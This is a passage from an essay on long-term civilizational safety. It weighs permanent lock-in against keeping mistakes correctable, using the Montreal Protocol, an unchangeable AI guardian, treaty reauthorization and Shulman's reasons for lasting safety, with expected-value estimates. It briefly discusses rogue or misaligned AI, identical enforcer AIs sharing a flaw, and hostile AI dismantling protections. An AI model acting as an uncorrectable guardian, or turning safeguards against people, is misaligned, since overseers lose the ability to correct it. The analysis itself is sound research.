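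These arguments make permanence seem possible, but nobody has built such an institution. Perfect copying would keep an AI's instructions from changing, but the AI could still misapply them in a situation the institution's founders never imagined. A tyrant could use the same methods to make their rule permanent.

If lock-in is possible, epistemic tools could have a permanent effect without lasting long themselves. They would only have to help people choose well when the choice becomes permanent. The proposal would then depend much more on getting that one decision right, and less on centuries of good behaviour.

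### Stability and correction

A civilization that can't forget what it knows may also be unable to correct its mistakes. European doctors preserved the anatomy of the Greek physician Galen for more than 1,300 years, including errors he had made by dissecting animals instead of people. They began to correct these errors in 1543, when Andreas Vesalius published what he had seen in human bodies.

AI might make some errors much harder to correct. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence can change his belief, and thinks social pressure might lead many people to do something similar with fashionable moral views. Forethought also worries that people relying on subtly misleading tools could hand the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. Since nobody knows how to check which minds are conscious, people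 could make either mistake permanent without realising it.

Three ways of protecting a safe society differ a lot in how they combine stability with the ability to correct mistakes.

| Protection | How it could fail | How people could correct a mistake in it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as the 1899 ban on gas projectiles | Governments ignore it or use a technology it doesn't cover | They would have to agree on a new rule |
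| A self-correcting institution, such as the Montreal Protocol | Capture, complacency or loss of skill | Regular reviews and votes |
| An AI guardian that enforces an unchangeable constitution | A flaw in its aims or its understanding | They couldn't, unless the founders had provided for it |

The Montreal Protocol shows how well self-correction can work. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can tighten limits on the gases it covers by a vote that binds every member. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. But the treaty is only 39 years old, and its members have cheap substitutes for most of the gases.

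In the relapse model, an AI guardian is worth far more than a self-correcting institution. A guardian with a 20% chance of a flaw that makes the future worthless, but that otherwise prevents every relapse, is worth about 80% of 999v, or 799v. A self-correcting institution with a 1% chance of permanent relapse per century is worth 95v. The guardian is worth more despite its large chance of disaster because permanence adds so much value in this model.

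The case for waiting before building an AI enforcer is much stronger once people are fairly safe. In a society with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a 1% chance of relapse, waiting a century loses only about 1.1% of the future's expected value. If a century of research cut the enforcer's chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%, waiting would raise the expected value to about 940v. So it makes sense to wait as long as another century of research would reduce the chance of a flaw by more than about one percentage point. This is a good argument for keeping institutions correctable at first, even for people who eventually want permanent protection.

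How much freedom people should give up for safety also depends on whether a danger will recur. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. The essay concludes that people should reject it because the permanent loss outweighs the better chance of survival.

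That is correct if the danger lasts for only one century. But if the 1% risk came back every century, the future would be worth only 99v. A world government that held total risk at 0.1% forever would make it worth about 949v, even after the 5% loss. People would therefore need to know whether the danger was temporary before accepting permanent rule to avoid it, and better forecasting might help them find out.

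Forethought suggests reauthorization clauses, under which major treaties would continue only if governments renewed them. These clauses would let people correct a bad treaty, but each renewal would also risk losing a good one. If governments had to renew a treaty every 25 years and had a 2% chance of wrongly letting it lapse each time, they would have about an 8% chance of losing it within a century. A safer version might keep the core protections in force by default and require regular votes only on the details.

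An AI guardian could also protect people's ability to correct mistakes instead of a particular set of policies. It might guarantee free debate and fair elections but let people decide everything else. That seems much better than enforcing today's moral opinions forever. However, the guardian would still have to judge what counts as fair debate when AI is more persuasive than any human, and its founders might define fairness badly.

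### Shulman's reasons for lasting safety

Not every reason to expect lasting safety depends on people staying wise. Shulman gives seven reasons in the 2022 comment that Pablo quotes.

| Shulman's reason | How much it depends on better reasoning |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Little |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization stop biological threats | Some, to build them in time |
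| Countries outside a nuclear war can survive its effects on the climate | Little |
| Cheap local production lets supply chains regrow after a disruption | Little |
| Space colonies survive disasters that strike one place | Little |
| AI that shares people's aims blocks AI that doesn't | A great deal, because people must know which AI to trust |
| Technology makes policies stable, for instance through AI that enforces bans on weapons of mass destruction | A great deal, because people must choose and agree on the policies |

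The first five reasons depend mainly on technology and wealth, though people would still have to maintain what they built. The last two depend much more on judgment, and they concern AI and war, two of the dangers that worry people most.

Shulman estimates the remaining risk in a stable, safe world at about one in a million per century. One reader of his comment thought that misaligned AI alone might keep it at 1–5%. Shulman replied that law-enforcing AIs would vastly outnumber any rogue AI and prevent it from growing. His reply is convincing if the rogue AI is an isolated case. But if the law-enforcing AIs were all copies of one model, they might share the same flaw, and having more of them would increase the danger.

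*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues for more modest confidence, saying that people could reasonably give a 5–10% chance to something securing humanity's long-term survival, such as a benevolent AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals. If we gave a 10% chance to a world that never relapses and a 90% chance to one with a 5% chance of permanent relapse per century, the average value would be about 121v. When a reader asked why the chance of lasting security should be 5% instead of 0.5%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgment. The average depends heavily on that judgment, since at 0.5% it would be only about 28v.

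The physical protections on Shulman's list could make a relapse less deadly if people became foolish again. Suppose they reduced the risk in a relapsed society from 20% to 2% per century. With a 5% chance of relapse and no recovery, a safe society would be worth about 68v instead of 24v. If relapsed societies also had a 50% chance of recovering each century, a safe society would be worth about 370v. Building protections that work even when people make bad decisions may therefore be a more realistic aim than making wisdom permanent. These protections would help least against a hostile AI or a permanent tyranny, which could dismantle them or turn them against the people they were meant to protect.
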